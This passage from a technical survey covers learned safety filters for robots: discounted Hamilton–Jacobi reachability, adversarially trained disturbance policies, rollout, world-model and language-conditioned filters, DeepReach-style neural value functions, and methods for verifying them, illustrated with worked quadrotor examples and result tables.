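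The 2019 paper mixes in a little of the present margin. With a disturbance included, the equation is

$$V_\gamma(x)=(1-\gamma)\,l(x)+\gamma\,\min\big\{\,l(x),\ \max_{u}\min_{d}V_\gamma(x^{+})\,\big\},\qquad 0<\gamma<1.$$

*λ-Reachability* (2026), which applies the method to humanoid robots, interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step.

The discount makes the update a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together:

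1. Suppose two guesses differ by at most ε at every state. Their best worst-case next values, after the maximum over u and the minimum over d, also differ by at most ε.
2. Taking the minimum with l(x) cannot widen the gap, because l(x) is the same for both.
3. The factor γ shrinks the gap to γε, and the term (1 − γ)l(x) cancels.

Repeated updates converge to a single solution from any starting point. The proof assumes an exact update at every state, so it does not cover neural network errors.

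### A chain of five states

A cart starts on an icy slope, 4 m from a ledge, with no disturbance. At 4 m it can stay or roll forward. At 3, 2 and 1 m the ice carries it one metre toward the ledge per step, whatever the control does. Once over the ledge, it stays there. The margin is −1 over the ledge and equals the distance to the ledge elsewhere. The true value is 4 at the starting point, because the cart can stay there for ever, and −1 at every other state.

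The discounted values follow by working back from the ledge:

V(1) = (1 − γ)·1 + γ·(−1),  V(2) = (1 − γ)·2 + γ·V(1),  V(3) = (1 − γ)·3 + γ·V(2).

The last column of the table applies the same formula to the decision to roll forward from 4 m.

| γ | V at 1 m | V at 2 m | V at 3 m | Q for rolling from 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.8 | −0.60 | −0.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 |
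| 0.9 | −0.80 | −0.52 | −0.17 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | −0.98 | −0.95 | −0.91 | −0.86 |
| 1 (true) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At γ = 0.9 all three sliding states have the right sign, but a filter that tests Q ≥ 0 would still let the cart roll until it is destroyed. The error is always in this direction because the present margin is never smaller than the minimum it partly replaces. V_γ is therefore never below V, so discounting can cause the filter to miss unsafe states but not to raise false alarms.

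A γ close to one removes the error but slows learning. If the first guess is −5 everywhere, the value at 4 m becomes positive after 8 sweeps with γ = 0.9, after 81 with γ = 0.99 and after about 8,100 with γ = 0.9999. Engineers therefore often start training with a lower γ and gradually raise it towards one, which they call annealing. Kim and Kim raised γ from about 0.905 per step to 0.9999.

Other discounts never change the sign of V. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a 2018 version by Akametalu and others that multiplies the whole future value by γ. In that version, the margin is negative at violations and zero elsewhere, so rolling from 4 m has the value −γ⁴, which is negative for every γ. However, every safe state has the value zero, so the value gives a filter no warning as the system approaches the edge, and a small network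 error can flip the sign anywhere in the safe set.

*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the 2019 discount as ad hoc. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) counts the control barrier-value function, whose sign is also exact, among the better-founded alternatives. The 2019 discount is still common in the robot experiments of 2025 and 2026.

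### How the worst case dropped out

Fisac and colleagues checked their learned values against analytic and numerical solutions in 2019, then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. These systems had no disturbance, so V was the best margin achievable if the system always behaved exactly as simulated. Ganai and colleagues' table of fourteen works from 2014 to 2023 lists seven that learn without a model of the dynamics, on states with up to 112 variables. None of the seven includes an adversarial disturbance.

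Training with random disturbances does not replace training against the worst case, because the learner averages over outcomes. If an action leads to a value of 3 with probability 90% and to −1 with probability 10%, the average is 2.6, and the action looks safe despite a 10% chance of failure. Ganai and colleagues recommend learning the probability of failure instead, by scoring a trajectory 1 if it ever fails and 0 otherwise. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes both a disturbance player and random transitions in the discounted equation, so the worst case covers only what the player controls.

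### Training a disturbance policy

Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, brought the adversary back by training a second network to play the disturbance. The loop has four parts:

1. The safe policy and the disturbance policy play simulated games, which supply transitions from x to x⁺ under u and d.
2. A critic Q(x,u,d) learns from each transition, using the discounted equation with the two policies' next moves in place of the maximum and minimum.
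3. The safe policy shifts towards controls that raise Q, and the disturbance policy towards disturbances that lower it.
4. A leaderboard ranks saved versions of both policies by playing them against one another. This helps to expose a policy that can beat only its latest opponent.

A poor safe policy makes the learned value V too low, which shrinks the region where the learner can operate, while a poor adversary makes V too high. Suppose the quadrotor's disturbance policy produces only 1.0 m/s² of the 1.5 m/s² it is allowed. The filter is then based on a net braking deceleration of 5 m/s² and doesn't start braking a 3 m/s descent until 0.9 m above the floor. If the disturbance reaches 1.5 m/s², the quadrotor hits the floor at nearly 1 m/s.

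That mistake is unlikely there, since pushing harder always helps the adversary. In harder problems, the worst disturbance may be a precisely timed sequence, such as a push just as a walking robot lifts a foot. Training improves the adversary in small steps, so it can stop at a policy that no small change would make worse for the robot, even though a very different policy would be worse. *MAGICS* (2024) accounts for how the critic and the two policies affect one another, but proves only local convergence. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the MAGICS algorithm for robots that compete with each other, with 62 observed quantities and 12 controls, and calls the result a scalable approximation to the Hamilton–Jacobi analysis.

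An adversary is also limited to the disturbances that the engineer gives it. For a walking robot, these may only be pushes to the body. A policy that survives all such pushes may still slip on a wet floor if no push has the same effect as lost friction.

### Monitoring by value and by rollout

A value-based monitor evaluates the learned Q for the proposed action and compares it with a threshold. This takes little computation, but any error in Q directly affects the decision.

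A rollout-based monitor simulates one step of the proposed action followed by the safe policy. It accepts the action only if the simulated system avoids the failure set and reaches a known safe condition that the machine can hold indefinitely, such as hovering or standing still. If the monitor rejects the next proposal, the filter uses the safe policy, whose rollout the monitor has already checked.

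Suppose a quadrotor is 1.5 m above the floor, descending at 3 m/s, and the learner proposes thrust equal to the craft's weight for 0.1 s. The monitor simulates that command and then full thrust against the strongest downdraught. The simulated craft stops 0.09 m above the floor after 0.8 s, so the monitor accepts the command. If the learner instead proposes switching the motors off, the simulated craft crashes after 0.44 s.

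A 0.4 s simulation that checked only for crashes would accept both commands. If it also required the vehicle to reach a hover, it would reject both. With this requirement, too short a horizon restricts the learner more but does not make it less safe.

The rollout does not use the critic. A poor safe policy makes the monitor reject more actions, but it cannot make the monitor accept an action that leads to a crash in simulation. The check still depends on the simulator and the disturbances it includes.

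Hsu and colleagues' rollout filter computes sets that contain every position the disturbance could force the system into while a tracking controller follows the simulated path, then checks that none of these sets touches an obstacle. They tested it on a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough to compute the true worst disturbance on a grid. The learned safe policy alone failed in some runs against that disturbance, while the rollout filter had no violations. However, Nguyen and colleagues report that the rollout filter overrode the driver about five times as often as a least-restrictive filter based on the grid solution.

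### Gameplay Filters

Nguyen and colleagues replaced those sets with one simulated game between the learned safe policy and the learned disturbance policy. At each check, the filter simulates the task controller's proposed action, then has the two policies play on, and overrides the action if the robot loses. One game would be enough if the learned disturbance were the worst possible, an assumption the set-based check doesn't need. Relying on it lets the filter override less often and use a simulation short enough to run during operation.

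The safe policy has to reach a stable stance as well as avoid falling. Let r(x) be a second margin, zero or positive where the robot is in such a stance. The value of this reach–avoid game satisfies

$$V(x)=\min\Big\{\,l(x),\ \max\big\{\,r(x),\ \max_u\min_d V(x^{+})\,\big\}\Big\}.$$

Ganai and colleagues give a discounted form whose immediate term, in the sign convention used here, is min{l(x), r(x)}. With this term, an interrupted game counts as lost unless the robot has already reached its stance, so discounting alone cannot make a losing state appear safe.

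Nguyen and colleagues tested their filters on two four-legged robots with different sensors and physical properties. Each filter used the manufacturer's robot model in a standard physics engine, with 36 state variables and 12 controls. Earlier filters for legged robots relied on simplified models, which were often accurate only near a normal gait, and could fail when a push or uneven ground moved the robot away from that gait. Nguyen and colleagues describe theirs as the first successful filter on a legged robot to use the full model. They trained it entirely in simulation, then tugged the real robots and walked them over terrain absent from the model. The filter kept the robots safe under large disturbances without the excessive caution typical of robust predictive filters. Because people and terrain supplied the disturbances, these tests do not show that the learned adversary was the worst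 possible.

*Winning a Won Game* (2026) tested safety filters on a quadruped jumping a 25 cm gap, in simulation and on hardware. In simulation, a trained disturbance policy pushed the robot's torso with up to 30 N. A reach–avoid filter, which requires only that the robot reach its target safely, often got it across but left it liable to fall on landing. A filter that also required the robot to stay safe afterwards had a significantly higher success rate.

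### Filters that work on images

Some failures, such as a robot arm spilling a drink, are hard to express as a distance. A safety filter for that arm would need a margin function for spilling and a state that includes the motion of the liquid. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, avoided specifying either by hand.

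One method uses a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, the latent state z, and predicts how an action will change it. A classifier trained on labelled examples supplies the margin l(z). Reinforcement learning then trains the safety value on the world model's predictions, so the robot need not repeat its failures during this stage. The filter can supervise either a trained policy or a person operating the robot remotely.

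The latent-space equation maximises over actions and has no disturbance player. The value is the best margin achievable if the world model is right, so a wrong prediction can make an unsafe action look safe.

### World models that mispredict

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car on a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The car hit an obstacle under the uncorrected latent filter and under two filters designed to handle uncertainty, UNISafe and ACoFi. UNISafe treats disagreement among several predictors as a sign of danger, but here the predictors all gave the same wrong answer. ACoFi compares the critic with its training target, but both came from the same faulty model, so the comparison showed no problem.

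Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one encoded from the next camera image. Recent errors set a radius around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest value of V within it:

$$\bar V(\hat z)=\min_{\|z-\hat z\|\le q} V(z).$$

The radius q grows when predictions miss and shrinks when they improve, up to a limit set from earlier trajectories. This restores a worst case over the current prediction error, but not one over the actions of an adversary at every later step.

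The hardware test had a robot arm tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed recorded motions, half of which had originally missed the bin, and counted how many of those each filter rescued. The 480 runs covered four filters and three conditions:

- In conditions like the training data, every filter rescued a substantial number.
- When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the uncorrected filter and ACoFi prevented few failures. UNISafe and the new filter still rescued many.
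- When the camera images were two thirds of a second old, the best of the three older filters achieved half as many rescues as the new one.

The recorded motions did not react to the filter. This gave UNISafe an advantage. In a simulated task with a live controller, UNISafe had the fewest failures under altered conditions but often stalled the arm. The new filter took about 40 ms per step, compared with 17 to 18 ms for the others.

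Its formal guarantee limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but does not limit how often accidents happen. With the settings used on the arm, the error may exceed the radius on up to 45% of steps, plus an allowance that shrinks in longer runs. This bound holds with a probability of 75% and assumes that new trajectories resemble the earlier ones, which can stop being true when the filter intervenes.

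### Safety rules given in words

A latent filter normally learns one failure set, so a new rule requires retraining. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a single critic that also receives the rule as text, such as an instruction to avoid the wine bottle. The method has no disturbance player and was tested only in simulation.

The table gives their results as percentages over 50 scenes per task. The robot had to move a block or wipe up dirt without touching the named objects. Each separate filter learned one rule.

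| Filter | Collisions, moving | Success, moving | Collisions, wiping | Dirt removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 100 | 84 | 62 |
| Separate, exact positions | 48 | 62 | 18 | 15 |
| Language, exact positions | 46 | 60 | 48 | 9 |
| Separate, images | 56 | 54 | 58 | 6 |
| Language, images | 46 | 40 | 72 | 6 |

The language filter that used images prevented some collisions, but in the wiping task it blocked most of the useful work, and the arm still hit a forbidden object in 72% of episodes. Filters given exact positions also failed often, so poor vision explains only part of the problem.

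Tabbara and colleagues also steered the arm straight at a forbidden object. Even with the filter, the arm touched the object in 26% of block-moving runs with objects from training and in 52% with new ones. The filter worked better in a stacking task with three blocks, where the rule specified which block to pick up next. The arm took the blocks in the right order in 80% of runs with the filter, compared with none without it, and in 82% when two colours were new.

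Training these critics still required a numerical margin from the simulator. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether eleven vision-language models could replace it by judging whether an image showed a violation. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 was the most accurate overall but detected only 56% of the failures, so a filter trained on its labels would learn to treat many failures as safe.

### A robot hand and the return of the sum

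*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* reports one of the larger hardware tests of a learned filter. A hand with 16 joints attempted 4,800 goals over 13.3 hours, 1,200 for each of the four combinations below, turning and shifting a lightbulb, a knife, a wineglass and a rubber duck without dropping them.

| Input to the controller | Filter | Goals reached | Drops |
|---|---|---|---|
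| Motion capture | No | 95.2% | 16 |
| Motion capture | Yes | 91.5% | 4 |
| Wrist camera | No | 71.8% | 88 |
| Wrist camera | Yes | 66.7% | 46 |

The wineglass accounted for 40 of the last 46 drops. During training, the experimenters randomised friction and pushed the object at random, but they did not use a trained adversary to oppose the hand.

The filter in these runs adds a learned correction to every command. It learns from a sum of rewards and does not use a Hamilton–Jacobi value. Each step before a drop earns up to one unit of reward, with less for a large correction. The sum can represent safety because the episode ends at the first drop, so the total measures how long the hand keeps hold of the object.

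In simulation with the rubber duck, the hand reached 91.3% of goals with this filter and dropped the duck on 4.5%. With a Hamilton–Jacobi filter that chose the nearest acceptable action, it dropped the duck about as often, on 4.8%, but reached only 82.0% of goals. With one that switched to the safe policy, it reached 79.3% and dropped the duck on 8.2%. With no filter, it reached 92.1% and dropped the duck on 9.1%.

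The comparison covers only one object, and the two kinds of filter were trained with different algorithms. The correction used one suited to thousands of parallel simulations, while the Hamilton–Jacobi critics used an adapted off-policy method, which learns from stored experience. The gap may therefore owe as much to training as to the choice between a sum and a minimum. Another drawback of the correction is that it does not supply a function whose sign marks the safe set and which an engineer could test against the HJI inequality.

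## Neural networks trained on the HJI equation, 2021–2026

Engineers who have a formula for the dynamics can train a network on the HJI inequality itself, without rewards or simulated episodes. Bansal and Tomlin did this for systems with up to ten state variables in *DeepReach* (2020), presented at a robotics conference in 2021. Their method adapts physics-informed learning, in which a network learns to satisfy a known equation instead of matching known answers.

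### How DeepReach trains a value function

The network takes a state x and a remaining time τ and returns one number, V_θ(x, τ), where θ stands for the network's weights. Each training iteration has four steps:

1. The program draws 65,000 random states, with times from the current training range.
2. Automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule through the network's layers, gives the network's time derivative and its gradient ∇V_θ at each sample.
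3. The program puts the gradient into the Hamiltonian H. In most mechanical systems the control and disturbance enter the dynamics linearly, so the best control and the worst disturbance follow from a formula.
4. It adjusts θ to reduce the average of

$$\big|V_\theta(x,0)-l(x)\big|+\lambda\,\Big|\min\Big\{l(x)-V_\theta,\ H(x,\nabla V_\theta)-\frac{\partial V_\theta}{\partial\tau}\Big\}\Big| .$$

The first term is the error at τ = 0, where V must equal l. Without this term, a constant network could satisfy the equation. The second term, the residual, measures how much V violates the HJI inequality, and λ sets its weight.

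For the quadrotor at 1.5 m, descending at 3 m/s with 0.2 s remaining, the true V is 0.99 m, and its derivatives with respect to height, descent speed and τ are 1, −0.2 and −2.1. Full thrust against the strongest downdraught gives H = −3 + 0.2 × 4.5 = −2.1, which equals the τ derivative, so the residual is zero. A network with the right value and τ derivative but a speed derivative of −0.1 would give H = −2.55 and a residual of 0.45.

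Because the loss contains derivatives, the choice of activation function matters. The common ReLU function makes a network piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant on each piece and jumps between pieces. Bansal and Tomlin used sine functions, whose derivatives are also smooth. On the two-aircraft game Air3D, networks using each of three other activation functions had mean squared errors about ten times as large as the sine network's.

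Training starts at τ = 0 and extends the horizon gradually, because the value at a long horizon depends on the values at shorter ones. For Air3D, training took about 16 hours on one GPU, and the network misclassified 0.43% of states by volume.

Bansal and Tomlin then posed the same game in absolute coordinates, with six state variables instead of three. Training took 17 hours and the accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the computation required depends more on how complicated V is than on the number of variables. They do not expect the method to avoid the curse of dimensionality in general.

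A nine-variable game with one pursuer and two evaders took 20 hours to solve. From some positions, the pursuer can force the evaders to collide with each other, although every pair of vehicles is safe when considered separately. A ten-variable problem, in which two cars pass a stranded vehicle on a narrow road, took 25 hours. All these tests were simulations.

### What each method needs to know

DeepReach needs the dynamics f and the bounds on u and d in a form that lets it compute the max-min at any state. Reinforcement learning needs only example transitions, so it can work without a convenient formula for the dynamics, such as when the transitions come from a physics engine with foot contacts or from a camera.

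DeepReach avoids three difficulties of reinforcement learning. It samples states directly, so it doesn't need a policy to reach the dangerous ones. It has no discount factor that makes unsafe states look safe. It computes the worst disturbance from ∇V instead of training an opponent, although a wrong gradient still gives a wrong disturbance.

The network's value function V has a finite horizon, which was one second in many of the published tests. A quadrotor descending at 6 m/s needs 1.33 s to stop in the worst downdraught, so the one-second V is 0.25 m higher than the infinite-horizon value. A filter that used the one-second V at that speed would act 0.25 m too late, even if the network were exact.

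### Small loss, wrong boundary

The loss averages over the whole state space, but the boundary of the safe set occupies little of it. A network can therefore satisfy the equation almost everywhere and still be wrong at that boundary, where the filter switches.

It can also be wrong over a wide region, because an error in one place can lead to a false solution elsewhere. The false zigzag solution for the 2 m canal has two peaks of 0.5 m and a valley of zero in the middle, where the true distance is 1 m. If a network rounds each of the three corners over 1 cm, the average violation of |W′| = 1 is only 0.0075, although the value in the middle is wrong by 1 m. Sharper corners reduce the loss further without correcting the value.

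The loss also ignores the direction of the violation. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) note in *ConDR* that a violation in one direction pushes V_θ above V and can create false negatives, while a violation in the other direction only makes the filter more cautious.

A correct boundary does not ensure a correct override, because the safe policy depends on the gradient of V. Suppose a network's value for the quadrotor is correct except for a ripple of 0.01 × sin(300v), an error of at most 1 cm. Near v = 3 m/s, the true derivative with respect to speed is −0.67, and the ripple adds between −3 and 3. The total is positive at about 43% of those speeds, so the computed "safe" action there is to switch the motors off.

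A constant error has the opposite effect. If V_θ is 1 m too high at every state, the policy is still optimal, but the filter switches to it far too late.

### Building in the terminal condition

Any error at τ = 0 carries over to longer horizons as training proceeds, and the first version of DeepReach had to balance that error against the residual by choosing λ. Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes*, removed the choice by writing

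$$V_\theta(x,\tau)=l(x)+\tau\,O_\theta(x,\tau),$$

where O_θ is the network's output. At τ = 0 the second term disappears, so the terminal condition holds whatever the weights are. Only the residual remains in the loss.

Singh and colleagues compared methods by recovered volume, the share of the state space that a network still classifies as safe after a statistical correction. The correction comes from Lin and Bansal's *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) and raises the threshold on V_θ until tests on random states support a chosen safety rate, here 99.99%. The table gives averages over five training runs. The goal in the wheel and rocket tasks is to reach a target, so for these tasks the volume is that of the states from which the target can be reached.

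| System (state variables) | DeepReach | With exact terminal condition | Training time (h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rimless wheel (2) | 44.1% | 51.4% | 1.5 |
| Car-like robot among five obstacles (5) | 41.4% | 61.1% | 2 |
| Rocket landing (6) | 0.4% | 33.4% | 2.5 |
| Three aircraft (9) | 62.3% | 68.6% | 4 |

A third version added l(x) to the network's output but left out the factor τ. It did worse than DeepReach on three of the four systems, so the improvement comes from making the condition exact, not merely from starting near l.

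For the robot among obstacles, a small error had a large effect. Before correction, the two methods recovered 92.4% and 95.1% of the volume of the unsafe set computed on a coarse grid. After correction, their safe volumes differed by almost 20 percentage points. The correction depends on the worst errors, which Singh and colleagues suspect lay in the narrow gaps between obstacles.

These systems had no disturbance, and the tests used no hardware.

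### Labels from simulated trajectories

Training sometimes failed even with an exact terminal condition. In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) trained such a network for a drone that moves only up and down between a floor and a ceiling. The network converged to a physically impossible solution whose safe set was much too large, and the correction removed the entire set.

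They added approximate solutions from model predictive control, which plans by simulating many possible futures. From a random starting state, a program simulates 100 random control sequences, keeps the best and searches around it, for ten rounds in total. The lowest margin on the best trajectory becomes a label for V at the starting state. Later states on that trajectory supply more labels with almost no extra computation, so 300 starting states produced about 10,000 labels for the drone in roughly a second.

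With no disturbance, these labels are conservative. If a simulated trajectory avoids failure, V is at least as large as its label, apart from time-step error. A state may still be safe when the search finds only failures, because a better control may exist.

Long searches give noisy labels, so the program refreshes the labels during training. It simulates only another 0.2 s and uses the network's value for the rest of the horizon. This improves the labels but can add the network's errors to them. A final phase gives 100 times the weight to states labeled unsafe that the network classifies as safe.

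The table gives recovered volumes at a 99.9% safety rate. The "equation only" networks had the exact terminal condition. The figures for the 40-variable system are shares of the true set.

| System (state variables) | Equation only | Labels only | Both | Training time with both (h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone (2, plus a thrust setting) | 0% | 0% | 24.6% | 0.1 |
| Small race car (7) | 0% | 0% | 76.1% | 5 |
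| Quadrotor near a pillar (13) | 71.3% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 3 |
| Publisher–subscriber system (40) | 38.2% | – | 97.1% | 2.8 |

The combined method recovered nearly all of the drone's true safe volume, which is 26.2%. Training on labels alone recovered no safe volume, even with about ten million labels, because the network reproduced their noise. Training on the full horizon from the start reduced the recovered volume to zero for both the race car and the quadrotor, so gradually extending the horizon is one of the most important parts of the method.

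The 40-variable result is less impressive than its size suggests. One variable influences the other 39 separately, so the problem splits into small ones, which allowed Feng and colleagues to compute the true answer. The network for the seven-variable car took longer to train. The car's tyres behave differently at low and high speeds, and the track has a complicated shape.

Feng and colleagues also tested the car's value function in simulation as a filter for a driving policy trained to imitate an expert. Without the filter, the policy crashed in all 30 runs, after 36 m on average. With a filter that limited how fast V could fall (γ = 1), the policy completed every 25-second run and covered 187 m on average. Each run started inside the recovered safe set, and the simulation included no disturbance.

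### Adding an adversary to the rollouts

A disturbance makes labels harder to compute, since a trajectory that survives one disturbance may fail under another. Searching over both players at once would be expensive. Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues (2025), in *MADR*, search over one player at a time:

- In the first set of simulations, the program searches for the best control while the disturbance follows the gradient of the current V_θ.
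- In the second, it searches for the worst disturbance while the control follows that gradient.

The network learns from both sets and from the HJI residual. Labels in the first set can be too high if the disturbance policy is weak, and labels in the second can be too low if the control policy is weak. These errors are not guaranteed to cancel.

A pursuit game between two wheeled robots, each with three state variables, allowed a comparison with a grid solution. The last column gives the share of 100 games in which a pursuer following the grid solution caught each method's evader. The games started from states just inside the true safe set.

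| Method | Unsafe volume | Overlap with true safe set | Evader caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid solution | 7.51% | 1.000 | 10% |
| MADR | 7.82% | 0.997 | 17% |
| DeepReach | 4.60% | 0.969 | 71% |
| ISAACS | 0.37% | 0.928 | 60% |

DeepReach missed at least 39% of the unsafe volume but still scored 0.969 for overlap, because most of the state space is safe under any method. ISAACS, the adversarial reinforcement learning method of Hsu and colleagues, missed at least 95% of that volume. In a separate simulation, a 13-variable quadrotor in wind stayed safe in 98.9% of 100,000 trajectories with MADR and 86.6% with ISAACS.

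MADR took 3.6 hours to train for the six-variable game, 4.2 hours for the quadrotor and 5.4 hours for a 20-variable game between two drones. DeepReach took 1.5 to 3.5 hours for the same systems on the same type of processor.

Teoh and colleagues then ran the pursuit game on real TurtleBots from six starting positions. A pursuer using the grid solution took 31 seconds on average to catch an evader using the same solution, 15 seconds to catch one using MADR and 11 seconds to catch one using DeepReach. When the evader used the grid solution, MADR caught it after 84 seconds and DeepReach after 355. Both networks had been trained on a horizon of only three seconds.

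For the 20-variable game, Teoh and colleagues flew two small Crazyflie quadrotors, with a workstation evaluating the network and sending commands 50 times a second. In three-minute flights, the pursuer held the evader within capture range for 11.6% of the time. Adding a second value function for staying close while no capture was possible raised that to 26.4%. They also set a drone against a human-controlled humanoid robot. The drone usually sidestepped the humanoid, but the humanoid's knee sometimes struck it.

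These experiments show that the learned gradients can control real machines. They are weaker evidence about safety filters, because the learned policies controlled the machines throughout and did not supervise a learning controller.

### Choosing where to sample

Extra labels give the network target values for V. Applying the equation at more informative states can also improve training. Dallas and colleagues generate states on the edge of the safe set with Pontryagin's maximum principle, which gives conditions that optimal trajectories must meet.

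A trajectory that only just avoids failure touches the failure set while moving along its surface. At that moment, l and its rate of change are both zero. The program finds such points, then integrates the motion backwards in time from them. A second vector, which starts as ∇l and evolves with the state, stays perpendicular to the edge of the safe set and determines the control at each moment. Isaacs's barrier in the car-park game also starts from such points of contact.

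For the quadrotor in still air, the only such point on the floor is h = 0 with v = 0. Half a second earlier, under full thrust, the quadrotor was descending at 3 m/s at a height of 0.75 m, exactly the distance it needed to stop. Every state on this backward trajectory lies on the edge of the safe set, where uniform sampling would almost never place a point.

Dallas and colleagues added these states to DeepReach's training data for a racing car with eight state variables. They made γ an extra input, so an engineer can change it without retraining. They report faster convergence and fewer failures than with uniform sampling, and they used this kind of training to produce the filter in their road test. The construction has no disturbance player.

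In *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Park and Tu (2026) simulate trajectories from random states and apply the HJI equation along them. The control and disturbance both follow the gradient of the current value function V_θ, with a little random noise added. The method needs neither labels nor a gradually extended horizon.

On the 40-variable system, the newer method's root-mean-square error was 10% of the size of V, compared with 57% for the method of Feng and colleagues, and training took 51 minutes instead of 83. It did much worse on the race car, where the network's safe set and the set of states its policy kept safe overlapped by 0.74, compared with 0.96 for the older method. The car's equations divide by its speed, and small numerical errors sent many simulated trajectories out of the relevant range, so the program sampled the wrong states.

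The overlap score can be misleading when there is a disturbance, because Park and Tu simulated the learned control against the learned disturbance. If the learned disturbance is too weak, the network's predictions can match the simulations and still be wrong.

On the race car, sampling where the residual is largest gave an overlap of 0.42, compared with 0.70 for uniform sampling.

### Convergence as the residual vanishes

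Hofgard (2024) proved in *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that DeepReach's approach is sound in the limit when the largest violation in a bounded region replaces the average. If a sequence of networks drives the largest violations of the equation and the terminal condition to zero, the networks' largest error relative to V in that region also goes to zero.

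In the proof, each network is the exact solution of a slightly altered HJI equation. As the alterations shrink, the upper limit of the networks is a subsolution of the true equation and the lower limit is a supersolution. A subsolution cannot exceed a supersolution, so both limits equal V. Hofgard also proved that networks with arbitrarily small violations exist.

Hofgard took a DeepReach network trained on an average loss for Air3D and trained it further to reduce the largest sampled violation. The original network was least accurate when the two aircraft faced each other. About five minutes of the extra training visibly improved the network's boundary there, which some 16 hours of training on the average loss had not done.

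The theorem still gives no guarantee for a particular trained network with a nonzero residual, because it describes a sequence of networks. It gives no rate of convergence, and therefore no bound on the distance between V_θ and V when the largest violation is, for example, 0.01. Sampling cannot reliably find the largest violation either, since a worse one may lie between the samples.

The proof also assumes that V has a gradient everywhere, but in many safety problems it doesn't. In the canal example, any smooth network W that is zero at both banks must have zero slope somewhere between them, and at that point it violates |W′| = 1 by a full unit, however long it trains. When V has a kink like the one in this example, a smooth network's largest violation cannot go to zero, and a false solution can have a tiny average violation.

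Hofgard considers Air3D smooth enough for the theorem. But Bansal and Tomlin describe the surface of its unsafe set as non-differentiable in places, and a smooth V with a non-zero gradient could not produce such a surface. The margin also has no gradient at the centre of the collision circle, because it is a distance.

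## Testing and proving neural value functions, 2023–2026

Hofgard's theorem applies in the limit as the residual goes to zero, but an engineer must decide whether to rely on a particular trained network with a nonzero residual. The network's safe set must exclude every unsafe state, so that the filter intervenes in time, and its safe policy must keep the system inside that set. The first requirement depends on the value V_θ and the second mainly on its gradient, so a network can meet one and fail the other, as the quadrotor's rippled value function did.

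### Functions that never exceed V

Let W(x, τ) be a smooth candidate for V, such as a trained network, with the signed residual

$$r(x,\tau)=\frac{\partial W}{\partial\tau}-H(x,\nabla W).$$

A subsolution W satisfies W ≤ l and r ≤ 0 at every point but, unlike V, does not have to reach equality in either. The comparison principle, a standard theorem about such equations, implies that W never exceeds V.

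To see why, suppose W(x, τ) ≥ 0 at the start and the controller applies the control that maximises the worst-case value of ∇W·f. The state moves while the remaining time shrinks, so W changes at the rate ∇W·f − ∂W/∂τ. The first term is at least H whatever the disturbance does, so the rate is at least −r, which is never negative. W therefore stays at or above its starting value until the time runs out. The margin l is never below W, so it also stays at or above that value, and V is at least as large as W was at the start.

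This argument covers both requirements because the control comes from the gradient of W, not from the unknown V. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) states the result for systems without a disturbance. The protection lasts for τ seconds.

Suppose a network has learned a braking rate of 4 m/s² for the quadrotor, when the true worst case is 4.5. For long horizons, its value at height h and descent speed v is W = h − v²/8. Full thrust raises W at a rate of v/8 even in the strongest downdraught, so W is a subsolution. At 3 m/s, the filter starts braking at a height of 1.125 m, and the quadrotor stops 12.5 cm above the floor. If the network has instead learned 5 m/s², then W = h − v²/10, which falls at a rate of v/10 under the same conditions. Its residual at 3 m/s is +0.3, and the filter brakes too late.

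### Raising the threshold by δT

A bound on the residual is enough to correct the second network. Suppose W ≤ l and r ≤ δ everywhere. Subtracting δτ from W lowers the time derivative by δ and leaves ∇W unchanged, so W − δτ is a subsolution and W ≤ V + δτ. Givens and colleagues conclude that, over a horizon T, the set where W ≤ δT contains every unsafe state. A filter can therefore override at W = δT instead of W = 0. Because the gradient is unchanged, the trajectory argument also applies to the existing safe policy.

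For the network that learned 5 m/s², δ is 0.3 at speeds up to 3 m/s. With a horizon of two thirds of a second, the shift is 0.2 m and the filter brakes at 1.1 m, only 0.1 m earlier than necessary. Lengthening the horizon to two seconds increases the shift to 0.6 m, so the filter brakes at 1.5 m.

Jang and Xiao proved a converse result for systems without a disturbance. If W satisfies W ≤ l but exceeds V by b at some state, the positive residuals along the path of W's own policy from that state must add up to at least b. These residuals may occur some distance along the path, so a zero residual at the starting state does not rule out an error in W there.

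Bounding the residual everywhere in a continuous region is hard. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) does this with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values can satisfy a set of formulas. Other methods provide weaker evidence or prove something different. The table lists four kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it establishes | Dynamics it covers | Disturbance | Largest system tested |
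|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold adjusted in operation | How often the network's next value meets a predicted bound | Those met in operation | Whatever occurs | Camera images |
| Rollouts from random states | What share of the claimed safe set fails | The simulator's | None, or one fixed opponent | 40 variables |
| Lipschitz bounds | Every state in a small ball succeeds | The stated equations | All within the bound | 12 variables |
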